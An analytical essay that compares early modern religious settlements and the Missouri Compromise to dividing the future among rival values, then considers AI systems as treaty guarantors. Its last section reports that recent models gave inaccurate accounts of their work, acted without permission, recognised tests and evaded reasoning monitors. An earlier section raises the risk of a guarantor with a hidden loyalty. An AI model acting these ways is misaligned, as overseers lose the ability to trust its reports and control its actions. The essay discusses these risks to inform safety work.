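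She also found that settlements with detailed power-sharing needed only weak guarantees. In Sudan in 1972, the emperor of Ethiopia offered little more than his personal word, but the agreement gave the south its own government and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The Peace of Westphalia also combined fairly unreliable foreign guarantors with strong internal protections, including shared courts and a veto for each religion in the Diet. These protections probably did more than the guarantors to make the peace last, though one treaty isn't enough to prove it.

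### Stronger states

Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue that religious freedom became possible only once states were strong enough to enforce the same rules on everyone. In *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the opening chapter of their book *Persecution & Toleration* (2019), they describe the arrangements in Germany before 1618 as "conditional toleration". Rulers kept order by placing religious groups under separate laws, and often in separate places. These arrangements could last a long time, but they were not religious freedom, and a shock could end them.

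Their main example is the Jewish community of Frankfurt. From 1462 the city confined Jews to one street about a quarter of a mile long, locked them in at night and made them wear a yellow ring. The community had its own laws and elected leaders, and its official number grew from 260 in 1543 to 2,700 in 1613. The city temporarily expelled them in 1614.

Johnson and Koyama argue that rulers relied on such arrangements because they were weak. A king who could not collect his own taxes or enforce his own laws needed the clergy to tell people to obey him, and in return he enforced the clergy's religion. As states built up their own officials and courts, they gained more from general rules, which apply to everyone whatever their religion. In the 1780s, for example, the Habsburg emperor Joseph II lifted many restrictions on Jews because he wanted all his subjects under one administration. He also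 made Jews take family names, attend secular schools and accept state control of their marriages.

Johnson and Koyama give ideas a smaller role. They conclude that the arguments of Locke and Bayle succeeded because rulers' incentives had changed. Symmachus, a Roman senator, had made a good case for religious pluralism in the fourth century, and Paulus Vladimiri had told a church council in 1414 that Christian and pagan nations could live in peace, but few people listened to either. *Realizing Religious Liberty* (Cato Unbound, 2019) quotes a passage in which Johnson and Koyama also deny that the religious wars ended simply because people grew tired of arguing about doctrine.

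France is an obvious problem for Johnson and Koyama's theory. Louis XIV had the strongest government in western Europe, and a weaker king could not have persecuted the Huguenots so thoroughly. Johnson and Koyama can reply that states went through a period of intense persecution before they gave up on religious uniformity, but if the theory allows for both persecution and toleration, it doesn't predict which one a strong ruler will choose.

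The economist James Robinson makes related objections in Cato Unbound's *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church* (2019). He accepts that a ruler who no longer needs the church could safely tolerate dissent, but he doesn't see why the ruler would want to. Britain built a modern financial and administrative state after 1688 while excluding Catholics from the throne, Parliament and public office. The bans on Catholics in Parliament and public office lasted until the late 1820s. In China, strong governments have had little need of an organised church but have still not tolerated religions that compete for people's loyalty.

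In the same exchange, Hans Eicholz credits competition among rulers. This fits the refugees of 1685 and 1732 better, since Brandenburg-Prussia took in Huguenots and Salzburgers partly because it wanted settlers. Such competition mainly helps people who can leave, and Louis XIV tried to prevent it by forbidding lay Huguenots to emigrate.

Johnson and Koyama are probably right that modern religious freedom required capable states, since somebody has to protect dissenters from their neighbours. Their theory explains less about why one treaty between hostile groups lasted longer than another. It also describes replacing such treaties with general rules, a change that some of the groups disliked. Joseph's general rules, for example, gave Jews rights as individuals but took away much of their community's power to govern itself.

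### Local bargains and fading belief

Wayne te Brake, a historian of popular politics, argues in *Religious War and Religious Peace in Early Modern Europe* (2017) that lasting religious peace came out of negotiation among rulers, their opponents and local communities. This peace was usually messy, and it did not require anyone to accept toleration as a principle. People worked out who could use the church at what hour, or where a congregation could worship without offending the neighbours.

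Local habits of coexistence help to explain why some settlements outlived the people who signed them. A village where two faiths have shared a church for fifty years has customs for settling the usual quarrels. But local habits can't protect anyone from a determined government. Some Muslims sheltered their Christian neighbours in Damascus in 1860, and many French Catholics had lived quietly beside Huguenots before the dragoons arrived. Local coexistence probably works best when the larger settlement keeps outsiders from interfering.

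A simpler explanation is that people came to care less about religion. People tend to become more liberal about things that matter less to them. A society may keep religion out of government to prevent fights or because religion no longer seems important to governing, and outsiders can't easily tell which. In the model, fading belief lowers c, so the range of deals widens and changes in power matter less.

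Fading belief does not explain why the Peace of Westphalia held in its early decades. The Elector Palatine in 1719 and the archbishop of Salzburg in 1731 plainly still cared a great deal about religion, and the peace held through both their quarrels. Fading belief is a much better explanation of why Catholics and Protestants in Germany no longer need a treaty today.

Weaker condemnation may have helped some settlements last, but long periods of peace may also have weakened condemnation, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. People find it hard to keep believing that God will punish a town for its heretics when the harvests stay good. But some people condemn a practice for reasons that experience does not test in this way, and their condemnation may never weaken.

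### From truce to principle

The philosopher John Rawls thought that a truce could slowly turn into principled toleration. His test for principled toleration is whether each group would keep to the terms even if it became dominant. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he uses sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants as his example of a mere truce, or modus vivendi. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other as soon as it was strong enough.

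In Rawls's account, people first accept toleration reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil war. Most have not worked out exactly what their religion implies for politics, so they can get used to the rules without feeling they have betrayed their faith. Over time they come to value the rules for their own sake. If the rules later conflict with their doctrine, many will adjust the doctrine instead of giving up the rules. The groups also come to trust each other more as the arrangement keeps working.

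The philosopher Richard Dees thinks trust has to come much earlier. In *Trust and Toleration* (2004), he argues that refusing to tolerate can be reasonable when groups deeply distrust each other, because a tolerated enemy may use its freedom to prepare an attack. Such groups will not see toleration as a sensible policy until they already have some trust. This resembles Walter's finding about civil wars and the commitment problem in the model. Rawls's first stage has to last a generation or more, and a side that expects betrayal may not wait that long.

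The German record suggests that a settlement can last without much trust between the two sides if both expect violations to have consequences, as Catholics and Protestants did after 1648. If Rawls is right, seventy years of such experience should have made the princes more attached to the rules. The Heidelberg crisis gives him some support, because the Protestant princes turned to petitions and envoys instead of armies. But they also took reprisals against Catholics in their own territories, so they still relied partly on threats.

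Rawls's test requires a case in which the stronger side could safely have broken the terms but chose not to, and such cases are rare in this history. The Huguenots stayed loyal during the mid-century revolts, which gave Louis XIV about as much reason to trust them as Dees could require, but he turned on them when he thought it was safe.

Joseph II comes closest to a ruler who tolerated a rival faith on principle, without being forced to. The Peace of Westphalia had left the Habsburgs free to suppress Protestant worship in most of their own lands, and no foreign power was about to make the emperor allow it. In 1781 he still let Protestants there worship in private, though he remained a Catholic and kept Catholicism as the dominant religion. But Johnson and Koyama read his reforms mainly as an attempt to build a more uniform state, and his successors tried to undo part of what he had done for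 the Jews.

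## Does the comparison hold when the condemned practice has victims?

A Catholic who disliked Joseph II's 1781 Patent of Toleration could complain that Protestant services offended God, but he could not point to anyone they had injured. If the future is divided, someone could use their share to keep slaves or to run computer programs that suffer. The reasons for tolerating a sermon across the border may not justify tolerating a torture chamber there. If the religious precedents apply only to harmless practices, they don't cover the hardest cases, in which the condemned practice has victims.

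### Souls and children

Early modern believers thought a heretic who won over his neighbour did him more harm than a murderer could, because the neighbour would suffer for ever.

Children seemed to need rescue most, because they had not chosen their religion. In January 1686 Louis XIV ordered officials to take Huguenot children between five and sixteen from their parents and have Catholics raise them. In 1858 papal police took six-year-old Edgardo Mortara from his Jewish parents in Bologna, because a servant had secretly baptised him when he was ill as a baby. Church law required baptised children to be raised as Christians, and Pope Pius IX, who believed he was protecting the boy, refused to give him back.

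So the condemners did see victims, but other people could see them only by accepting the condemners' theology. To think that Edgardo's parents were harming him, one had to believe that a Jewish upbringing endangered his soul. People can recognize the harm of slavery without sharing a theology. Enslaved people also escaped when they could, while adult Lutherans, the supposed victims of heresy, said they were fine and wanted to be left alone. How people respond to their treatment is good evidence of whether it harms them, though small children and animals can't give this evidence, and people brought up to accept their condition may not.

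The religious settlements also involved victims in the ordinary sense, namely the dissenters whom rulers persecuted. The Diet ordered the death penalty for Anabaptists in 1529, and Lutheran princes later had to stand by while Catholic neighbours jailed or expelled Lutherans. If a view's share of the future would include a practice that has victims, the right to emigrate and the 1648 protections for dissenters are closer precedents than the clauses that protected the Mass.

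### The calf and the infant

Locke would let a congregation sacrifice a calf but not an infant, because his test was whether the law allowed the act outside church. Killing an infant is illegal at home, so it is also illegal in church. Meliboeus, who owns the calf, may kill it at home and burn any part he likes, so he may do the same at a religious meeting. Locke left the worshippers to consider whether the sacrifice pleased God.

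Locke allowed one exception. After a cattle plague, a ruler could forbid everyone to kill calves until the herds recovered. That law would also stop sacrifices, but its purpose would be to save cattle, and it would apply equally to butchers. Similarly, he held that a ruler who thought washing infants prevented disease could order parents to wash them, but could not order baptism to purify their souls. Locke thought this was obvious if one imagined that the child was Jewish. Under his rule, the police would not have taken Edgardo Mortara from his home.

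The rule suited Catholics, Lutherans and Jews because they largely agreed on what counts as an injury to someone's life, liberty or property. It helps much less when people disagree about who can be injured. Locke considered the calf Meliboeus's property, while the animal welfarists in Tomasik's example consider it the victim. Locke's own record also shows how easily someone deciding who can be injured can leave people out. He contributed to the constitution of the colony of Carolina, which let slaves join any church they liked but gave their owners absolute power over them.

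Carlsmith draws a similar line between wasting one's own domain and abusing someone inside it. He thinks turning nearly all the galaxies within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But if the paperclip-lovers respect everyone else's rights, he sees the dispute as competition for land, which doesn't justify the violence that self-defence would. He also thinks a powerful visitor to a peaceful, painless civilisation of paperclip-makers should mostly leave them alone.

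Toleration does not extend to abuse, and parents may not torture their children even in private. Carlsmith argues that outsiders who cross a boundary to stop abuse are often protecting the victim's own boundary. They can also stop the abuse without conquering the whole place. In a story by Yudkowsky, humans who discover aliens that eat their own conscious children look for ways to save the children while preserving the rest of the aliens' culture.

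Carlsmith applies the same rule to digital minds. Once personal computers can create minds that suffer, owning the computer should not entitle someone to abuse them, just as owning a house does not entitle a parent to abuse their children. But he doubts that consciousness is a clear enough test of who deserves protection. Aliens with a slightly different concept of consciousness might examine human brains and decide that we lack what matters. He tentatively suggests considering how sophisticated a mind is and how far it acts as an agent, but admits that any such test relies on particular values. So two parties could agree to ban the abuse of digital minds, and one could still run a billion programs while sincerely denying that any of them was a victim.

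### Slavery and the Missouri line

The United States tried to divide territory between people who held slaves and people who thought slavery was evil. The Constitution of 1787 protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped slavery in other states. In 1820 Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. It also prohibited slavery "forever" north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Territory, the land bought from France in 1803. According to the National Archives' *Missouri Compromise (1820)*, the line held for 34 years.

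Enslaved people had no say in the Missouri Compromise. Congress let only free white men vote for delegates to Missouri's constitutional convention. Religious dissenters had no say in the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 either, but most of them could leave. A Lutheran weaver who moved from Bavaria to Saxony was safe there. The section of the Missouri act that banned slavery north of 36°30′ also let owners pursue escaped slaves across that line. The nearest equivalent at Augsburg was the rule that serfs could leave only with their lord's consent.

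Many northern states avoided helping slave-catchers. In 1842 the Supreme Court ruled that the states did not have to enforce the federal law on fugitives, and several then forbade their officials to take part. Southern politicians demanded a stronger law as part of a wider bargain in 1850, which also admitted California as a free state. U.S. Congress' *Fugitive Slave Act*, approved that September, made it much harder for opponents of slavery to keep out of it:

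- A federal marshal who refused a warrant owed a fine of $1,000. If his prisoner escaped, even without his help, he could owe the owner the person's full value.
- Officers could summon bystanders, and the act commanded "all good citizens" to assist.
- The accused could not testify. A commissioner decided the case quickly, and other courts could not block his order to send someone back.
- The commissioner earned $10 if he ruled for the owner and $5 if he found the proof insufficient. Defenders said the larger fee covered extra paperwork.
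- Anyone who hid or helped a fugitive risked a $1,000 fine and six months in prison, and owed another $1,000 in damages for each person who got away.

The right to emigrate had let German dissenters leave, and it had let neighbouring princes help them by taking them in. But the duty to return fugitive slaves denied them a legal escape and required free states to help send them back. A Bostonian who had thought of slavery as a distant wrong might now have to take part in it.

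In May 1854 officials in Boston arrested Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia. A crowd attacked the courthouse, a guard was killed, and troops marched Burns to a ship through streets full of protesters. The textile magnate Amos Lawrence wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed conservative supporters of compromise and woken up mad abolitionists.

That same week Congress passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, which cancelled the Missouri line and left settlers in the new territories "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way" (House Divided, *Kansas Nebraska Act*). This gave the white settlers something like a prince's right of reformation. DocsTeach's *Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854* describes how supporters and opponents of slavery rushed to Kansas to win the first election, and the contest turned violent. Opponents of the act helped to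 found the Republican Party.

Then, in 1857, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never had the power to draw the line, because it could not ban slavery in the territories. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, had sued for his freedom after his owner, an army surgeon, took him to live at a fort north of the line. The court also ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. Five of the nine judges came from slave states. Protestants had similarly complained of bias on the emperor's Aulic Council, but the Council had at least accepted that they had rights under the treaty.

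When the Civil War began in 1861, most northern voters were still willing to leave slavery alone where it existed, and the Republican platform of 1860 had promised to do so. The southern states seceded because they feared losing control of the national government and of slavery's future. With more cautious leaders, the division might have lasted decades longer, so the war does not show that a border can never hold when the practice it protects has victims.

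When a practice has victims, the length of a peace is a poor measure of how good the settlement was. A lasting settlement that permitted slavery in the United States would have been a disaster for the enslaved people, whose number grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

### Rotten compromises

*I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (Margalit 2006) asks whether the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison was right to call the bargain between North and South "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell". The philosopher Avishai Margalit generally favours compromise and thinks peace can justify leaving some injustice in place. But he would forbid a "rotten compromise", an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order of permanent, systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating humans as nonhumans. He thinks such an order undermines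 morality itself, because morality depends on recognising our shared humanity. The people who suffer under it are usually not parties to the agreement.

The Constitution did not create slavery, so Margalit asks whether it helped maintain slavery. He thinks the union probably weakened slavery in the end, but he judges the framers morally by what they could have expected in good faith when they made the bargain. He thinks that to justify it, they had to expect the union to end slavery within about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the whole lives of living people for the benefit of their descendants. His only exception is for a rotten compromise that is necessary to prevent much worse cruelty.

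Margalit says the twenty-year wait before Congress could ban slave imports pushed this limit. He is too generous to the framers, because ending imports freed nobody already enslaved, and the Constitution set no date for freeing them.

A Commonweal reviewer of Margalit's later book asks what it means to "maintain" a cruel regime. Even negotiating with such a regime gives it some legitimacy, so Margalit's ban on maintaining one could cover nearly any agreement. Yet Margalit approves of the alliance with Stalin against Hitler, arguing that Nazism was different because it rejected the idea of shared humanity altogether. The reviewer doubts that killing people because they are Jews is so much worse than killing people because they are bourgeois.

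This vagueness is a serious problem for a division of the future, since every party to one promises not to interfere with the others. The American case suggests narrowing the ban to active help. Leaving slavery alone in South Carolina could have been the best choice available if the alternative was a terrible war. Catching people who had escaped from there is much harder to defend. Margalit seems to recognize this difference too. According to the reviewer, he condemns the Allies' agreement to send Soviet soldiers home after the Second World War, when many faced prison camps or death there.

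Margalit's definition also refers only to humans. It could be extended to any being that can suffer, but then people who disagree about whether digital minds can suffer would also disagree about which compromises are rotten.

### The case for leaving bad communities alone

The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas doubts that anyone can draw these limits for everybody. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes a free society as an archipelago of communities, each living under its own authority. A community may be quite illiberal internally, as long as its members are free to leave. In a 2023 interview with Aaron Ross Powell, *Under Liberalism, a "Civil" War Avoids a Nasty, Actual One*, he says that liberals who declare slavery or racism intolerable are departing from the basic principle of tolerance.

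Without defending slavery, he argues that liberals cannot use justice to set the limits of toleration, because disagreement about justice is why people need toleration. He says everyone agrees that murder is wrong only because the word means wrongful killing, and people still disagree about whether abortion, euthanasia, execution or killing in war counts. Since thoughtful people on each side fail to persuade the others, he thinks they have to separate, fight or agree on a "fudge". In his view, power settles the outcome, and a good liberal on the winning side remembers that winning did not make him right.

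Kukathas has a point about the danger of giving one authority the power to correct everyone else, as the Huguenots learned. But his own theory rules out more than the interview suggests. It depends on people being able to leave, and a slave can't, nor can a small child or a program whose owner controls the only computer it runs on. So he could support a ban on slavery on the grounds that slaves can't leave, without settling what justice requires. The right to leave would also have to be usable in practice, and for the landless labourers of Salzburg it barely was.

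He also gives too little guidance to the side that has power. If the North could have ended slavery with little loss in 1850, knowing that power decides such questions would not have helped it decide whether to do so. Disagreement is also weak evidence that both sides have a reasonable case when one side profits from the practice and the people harmed by it have no voice in the debate.

### A quilt with some patches missing

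In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues apply a similar view to artificial intelligence. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They reject the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics given enough time and information. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they picture society as a quilt of communities with different values, held together by courts, legislatures and customs of compromise. They want each community to shape the AI systems it uses, within limits that the wider society sets.

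Leibo and colleagues deny that their position means "anything goes". Most people condemn war crimes, for example. They treat this condemnation as a norm with a particular history, which some political systems defend because it protects pluralism, without claiming that it is a timeless truth. They respond to the charge of relativism by calling their position pragmatic and saying that they aim to stop conflicts from getting out of control.

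Stability is too weak a standard for anyone who thinks some practices are atrocities regardless of their effect on it. The Missouri Compromise line did a good deal to contain conflict, and abolitionists threatened that peace. Leibo and colleagues could reply that a country which kept millions of people out of its courts and legislatures was suppressing a conflict instead of managing it. They want power spread among many centres, but they also accept that coercion or habit can keep a society stable while many of its members reject the rules. To explain why enslaved people should have had a say, they would need to argue, on grounds other than stability, that enslaved people counted as much as their owners.

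Their approach is more useful for getting a common rule adopted, because the parties can support the rule for different reasons. A Quaker might want to ban slavery because he believes God made everyone equal, and a merchant might want to ban it because he fears a revolt.

### What a settlement can leave alone

Parties can reasonably set aside their condemnation of a practice when it harms people only by the standards of the condemner's own doctrine and those people are free to leave. These conditions cover the Mass, idolatry and warehouses full of paperclips. They probably also cover the galaxies full of minds engineered only for pleasure, if those minds are as content as their makers intend. That case is closer to the borderline, because some people would say that designing a mind to want nothing else wrongs it.

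The settlement needs a common minimum rule against slavery and torture that applies in every share. The victims object and cannot leave, and a border that keeps rescuers out helps to trap them. Without such a rule, people who condemn these practices would have to make a promise that they would have good reason to break. In the bargaining model, someone who believes that a rival's share holds billions of tortured minds has a very large c, so even a small gain in power could tempt him to attack.

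A minimum rule can also be abused. Pius IX was enforcing one when he kept Edgardo Mortara. The rule should therefore specify conduct, as Locke's cattle law did, and people who don't share the accuser's doctrine should be able to see the harm. The offender's agreement that the conduct is harmful can't be required, since many slaveholders insisted that slavery was good for the slaves.

The hardest disputes will be about beings, such as Locke's calf or a computer program, that one party sees as victims and the other sincerely sees as property. A trade may sometimes help. An owner who believes his programs feel nothing might lose little by redesigning them so that nobody thinks they suffer, while the other side would gain a great deal. A sadist would refuse such a trade because he wants the suffering.

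If the parties can't agree even on this, they can still refuse to return anyone who escapes. The elector of Saxony could not stop the duke of Bavaria from persecuting Lutherans, but he never had to send back those who fled to Saxony.

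## What could advanced AI change about enforcing a settlement?

The German settlements depended on rival armies, slow courts and foreign guarantors that were fighting their own wars. Forethought expects superintelligence to allow much stronger enforcement. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that it could enable "iron-clad contracts", so groups could make deals even if they had no reason to trust each other.

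In the bargaining model, a side that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack early. If a contract could keep the border in place even if the balance of military power shifted, that side would do better to sign than to fight.

### Keeping a goal unchanged

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The paper calls a feature of the world locked in once events have ruled out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. MacAskill summarises the paper in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

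Human institutions drift because their members die and successors read the rules differently. An AI's goals and knowledge are stored as numbers, which a computer can copy exactly and repair. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, each copy of a given bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, and every check restores the majority version. The bit goes wrong only if at least two copies flip between the same two checks, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of an error falls to about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that nobody tampers with them.

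A useful enforcer has to learn, and learning changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so preserving the file is not enough. MacAskill proposes storing the original AI and reloading it from time to time to check that its successors still have the same goal. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. This works only if the original can understand a successor with far more experience and can't be fooled by it.

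Tomasik doubts that anyone could reliably preserve goals in complex systems that keep learning for billions of years. Reloading the original system to check its successors partly answers this doubt, because the successors can change as long as the original can still recognise a bad change.

### How an AI would replace armies and foreign guarantors

MacAskill mostly describes a single dominant power that wants to make its own constitution permanent, but he thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. For a division of the future, the parties would have to do roughly the following:

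1. Agree on a text and train an AI whose goal is to enforce it. This assumes that developers can give an AI a chosen goal and can tell whether they have succeeded.
2. Let each other inspect the result. Both sides need to be able to read an AI's goals from its weights, which MacAskill says future advances could make possible "in principle at least".
3. Make every military and police AI and robot on both sides obey the treaty. One hidden army or factory would defeat the purpose.
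4. Let the guarantor watch for anyone building forces outside its control and stop them. This requires surveillance inside every share, including the shares of people who keep the treaty.

If an advanced AI could enforce a settlement against either side, a shift in the balance of power would no longer let one side break it. Nobody would have to wait for a foreign king to find it convenient to help. In Salzburg in 1731, such a guarantor could have held Archbishop Firmian to the three years' notice required by the Peace of Westphalia, but it would first have had to decide whether the Protestants he was expelling were rebels, as he claimed.

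The parties would be in most danger while handing over their forces. Two powers placing their armies under a common AI would face the disarmament problem that Walter found in civil wars, and they would have to rely on the older protections until the handover was complete.

The parties might not have much time to set up a guarantor. Forethought predicts that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, would probably leave one country or alliance far stronger than all the others. That leader would have little need for a treaty and could offer the rest something like the pardon that Louis XIII gave the Huguenots at Alès. A guarantor for a bargain between equals would have to be working before one side pulled ahead, unless the leader chose to bind itself.

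Distance also makes enforcement harder. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours. Delegates sent by radio from its edge would take about 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to return. The congress could send inspectors with its decisions, but a distant galaxy might destroy the inspectors, and it isn't clear who would find out or could do anything about it.

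He thinks a mixture of factions in every galaxy, each strong enough to restrain the others, might work better. Alternatively, the parties could agree on one compromise package before anyone leaves and send it everywhere, which would remove the temptation to seize extra territory. An AI guarantor would have to travel with the first settlers because it could not police them from home.

Some borders might need no guarantor. MacAskill considers the possibility that star systems will be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever holds one first could keep it indefinitely. Each view would then have a more secure version of the right German princes received in 1555 to choose Lutheranism or Catholicism for their territories. But rescuers couldn't get in either, so a common rule against slavery or torture would need an enforcer inside each view's territory before its owner became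 able to keep outsiders out.

### Who would control the guarantor?

If one party trains an AI guarantor, it could build in a hidden loyalty to itself that the other side's inspectors might miss. If the parties train it together, each has to show its most advanced methods to a rival. Each could instead build its own, with neither guarantor able to act without the other, but this would bring back the deadlocks of the Imperial Diet. A deadlock that left a disputed church with whoever had held it in 1624 did little harm, but one that left a torturer free to continue would do a lot.

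Advanced AI could also let parties test how a settlement would be interpreted before they sign it. They could put thousands of imaginary cases to the AI guarantor, which the estates at Augsburg had no way to do. With such a guarantor at Augsburg, a Catholic envoy might have asked what would happen to a monastery that a Lutheran prince seized in 1560, and a Lutheran envoy would have heard the answer. That would have exposed the disputes that later wrecked the peace, but the estates might then never have agreed to one. If the parties instead keep their wording vague and trust the guarantor to fill the gaps, they give it more power than the emperor's Aulic Council ever had.

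If an AI system guarantees the settlement, someone has to decide who can change that system. A party that can retrain the guarantor or switch it off can also break the treaty, which leaves the other side no safer than a religious minority relying on a king's promise. If nobody can change the guarantor, a mistake in its training lasts as long as the system does. AI developers have good reason to want systems that people can correct, but letting any single party correct the guarantor would also let that party subvert it. Requiring everyone's consent prevents this, though it also lets a party that benefits from a fault block its repair.

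### What permanent enforcement would preserve

If the Peace of Augsburg had had such a guarantor, it would have removed Gebhard Truchsess from Cologne without a war and kept Lutheran administrators out of the northern bishoprics. The guarantor might have prevented the Thirty Years' War, which is a very good argument for having one.

But rulers could have gone on making their subjects conform or leave, and Calvinists would have been protected only if the machine accepted their claim to hold the Augsburg Confession. The negotiators of 1648 corrected these faults because the old treaty had collapsed. If enforcement is perfect, a bad treaty never collapses, and the parties who benefit from it have little reason to renegotiate it.

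Weak enforcement has also protected people. An AI guarantor instructed to enforce the American Constitution's fugitive slave clause would have returned every fugitive it could find, however reluctant the northern states were to help. Anthony Burns's arrest might never have troubled conservative Bostonians if they could have left enforcement entirely to machines.

Permanently enforcing a settlement might preserve the parties' condemnation of each other as well as the settlement's terms. The gradual change of doctrine that Rawls hoped for might never happen. Forethought suggests that people may one day be able to choose their own beliefs precisely, so that a religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith. Powerful people might also live indefinitely, or design successors who share their views. Such people could keep to a settlement for a million years and still want to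 suppress their neighbours.

People excluded from the negotiations have the most to lose. Tomasik reluctantly accepts that compromises give more to those with more power, whatever we consider fair. An ordinary treaty reflects the balance of power when the parties sign it, but that balance can change, as it did for the Calvinists between 1555 and 1648. If a permanent guarantor had enforced the 1555 settlement, growing stronger would not have helped them.

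Some beings left out of a settlement could never bargain for themselves. Forethought observes that many past victims of discrimination won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do. Designers could also make digital minds that enjoy their work and never complain about it, even if it wrongs them. A settlement that gives rights only to beings who demand them would exclude such minds, and a tireless guarantor enforcing it would protect their owners.

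A limited or temporary contract is less dangerous, but it may not stay that way. MacAskill illustrates "lock-in escape velocity" with a world government whose leaders can at first secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. He adds that the world might start by committing only to some minimal moral norms, which could gradually lead to much more thorough lock-in. A common rule against torture is still worth having, but the surveillance used to enforce it could also be used to enforce rules that nobody agreed to.

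MacAskill also acknowledges that leaving values open can seem reckless, since a later generation might let a fascist movement take over. He still wants to keep options open for now, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to do it. Parties could sensibly make it harder to reverse a ban on slavery than to redraw a border, because they are much more likely to regret the border.

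### Contracts can enforce threats too

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that bargaining between views with different values will encourage threats. For example, Alice might threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Even if he pays and she harms no animals, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, because she spends his money on things he considers worthless.

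Forethought argues that even a few carried-out threats could cancel the gains from trade, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. For illustration, suppose people use 99 percent of the future's resources well, with each percent adding 1 unit of value, and use the last 1 percent to carry out threats. If that last percent is a hundred times as bad as an ordinary percent is good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone might reach that ratio because they think suffering matters more than happiness, or because terrible suffering turns out to take far fewer resources to produce than great happiness.

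The result is worse on a view in which the total value of good things has an upper limit, the total badness of bad things has none, and the two are counted separately. Suppose good things can contribute at most +100, which a few galaxies could reach, and each galaxy of torture counts as −1. In a future with a billion galaxies, threats carried out in one galaxy in a million would contribute −1,000, and all the good in the other galaxies could still contribute at most +100.

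Other views are much less sensitive. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is still likely if people add the good and bad together before applying any limit, and do not give the bad much extra weight. They admit they have not studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little about threats, partly because describing one can help someone make it.

Extortionists sometimes have to carry out their threats, because they misjudge their targets or because some targets refuse on principle so that nobody will threaten them again. An extortionist with perfect information would never have to, since he would only threaten people who were going to give in. Unbreakable contracts make this problem worse, because if Alice can bind an AI to keep her promises, she can also bind one to carry out her threats, even after Bob has refused and she has nothing left to gain.

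Extortion also complicates trades in which one side pays an owner to redesign programs that seem to suffer. Once people know that others will pay for this, some will build such programs to sell the redesign. People who think it wrong to threaten anyone may lose most of their resources to those who are willing to, even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

The obvious remedy is for the guarantor to refuse to enforce threats and to stop people from carrying them out. It would need to distinguish extortion from legitimate deterrence, which isn't easy. Prussia deliberately did something the elector hated when it closed a Catholic church in 1719, but it did so to get back the nave that the treaty guaranteed to the Reformed of Heidelberg, a justification Alice lacks. A guarantor could test whether a threat was meant to restore what a treaty guaranteed, provided the treaty had settled what each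 side was entitled to. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would be stable. Those who expect to profit from threats would presumably vote against such a system.

In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed another defence: an agent could adopt a "surrogate goal", coming to dislike some harmless event exactly as much as the outcome it really fears. An extortionist might then threaten the harmless event instead, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. The defence would work only if the extortionist believed the new dislike was genuine, and the agent would still lose resources whenever it gave in.

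### How reliable are present systems?

No present AI is anywhere near trustworthy enough to control two rivals' armies. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could finish harder tasks without human help than its predecessors. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it had become less honest about what it had or had not done and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. A treaty guarantor would need to be especially good on both counts, since it has to report violations truthfully and stay within the powers the parties gave it.

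Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. An AI guarantor of a settlement would face the same trade-off. It could be too timid to protect people like the Protestant servants expelled from Salzburg in November 1731, or so bold that it started to govern the parties itself.

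OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the company's safety report on it. According to the report, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but he thinks that for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

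Testing alone is unlikely to settle the matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can try a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on narrower tests and on observing its models in use. It also reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests have some predictive value.

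That kind of evidence is useful for an office assistant, which does similar work millions of times. Developers have far less evidence about an AI that guarantees a treaty, because the situations that matter most, such as one party trying to seize everything, might never have occurred before the AI has to handle one.

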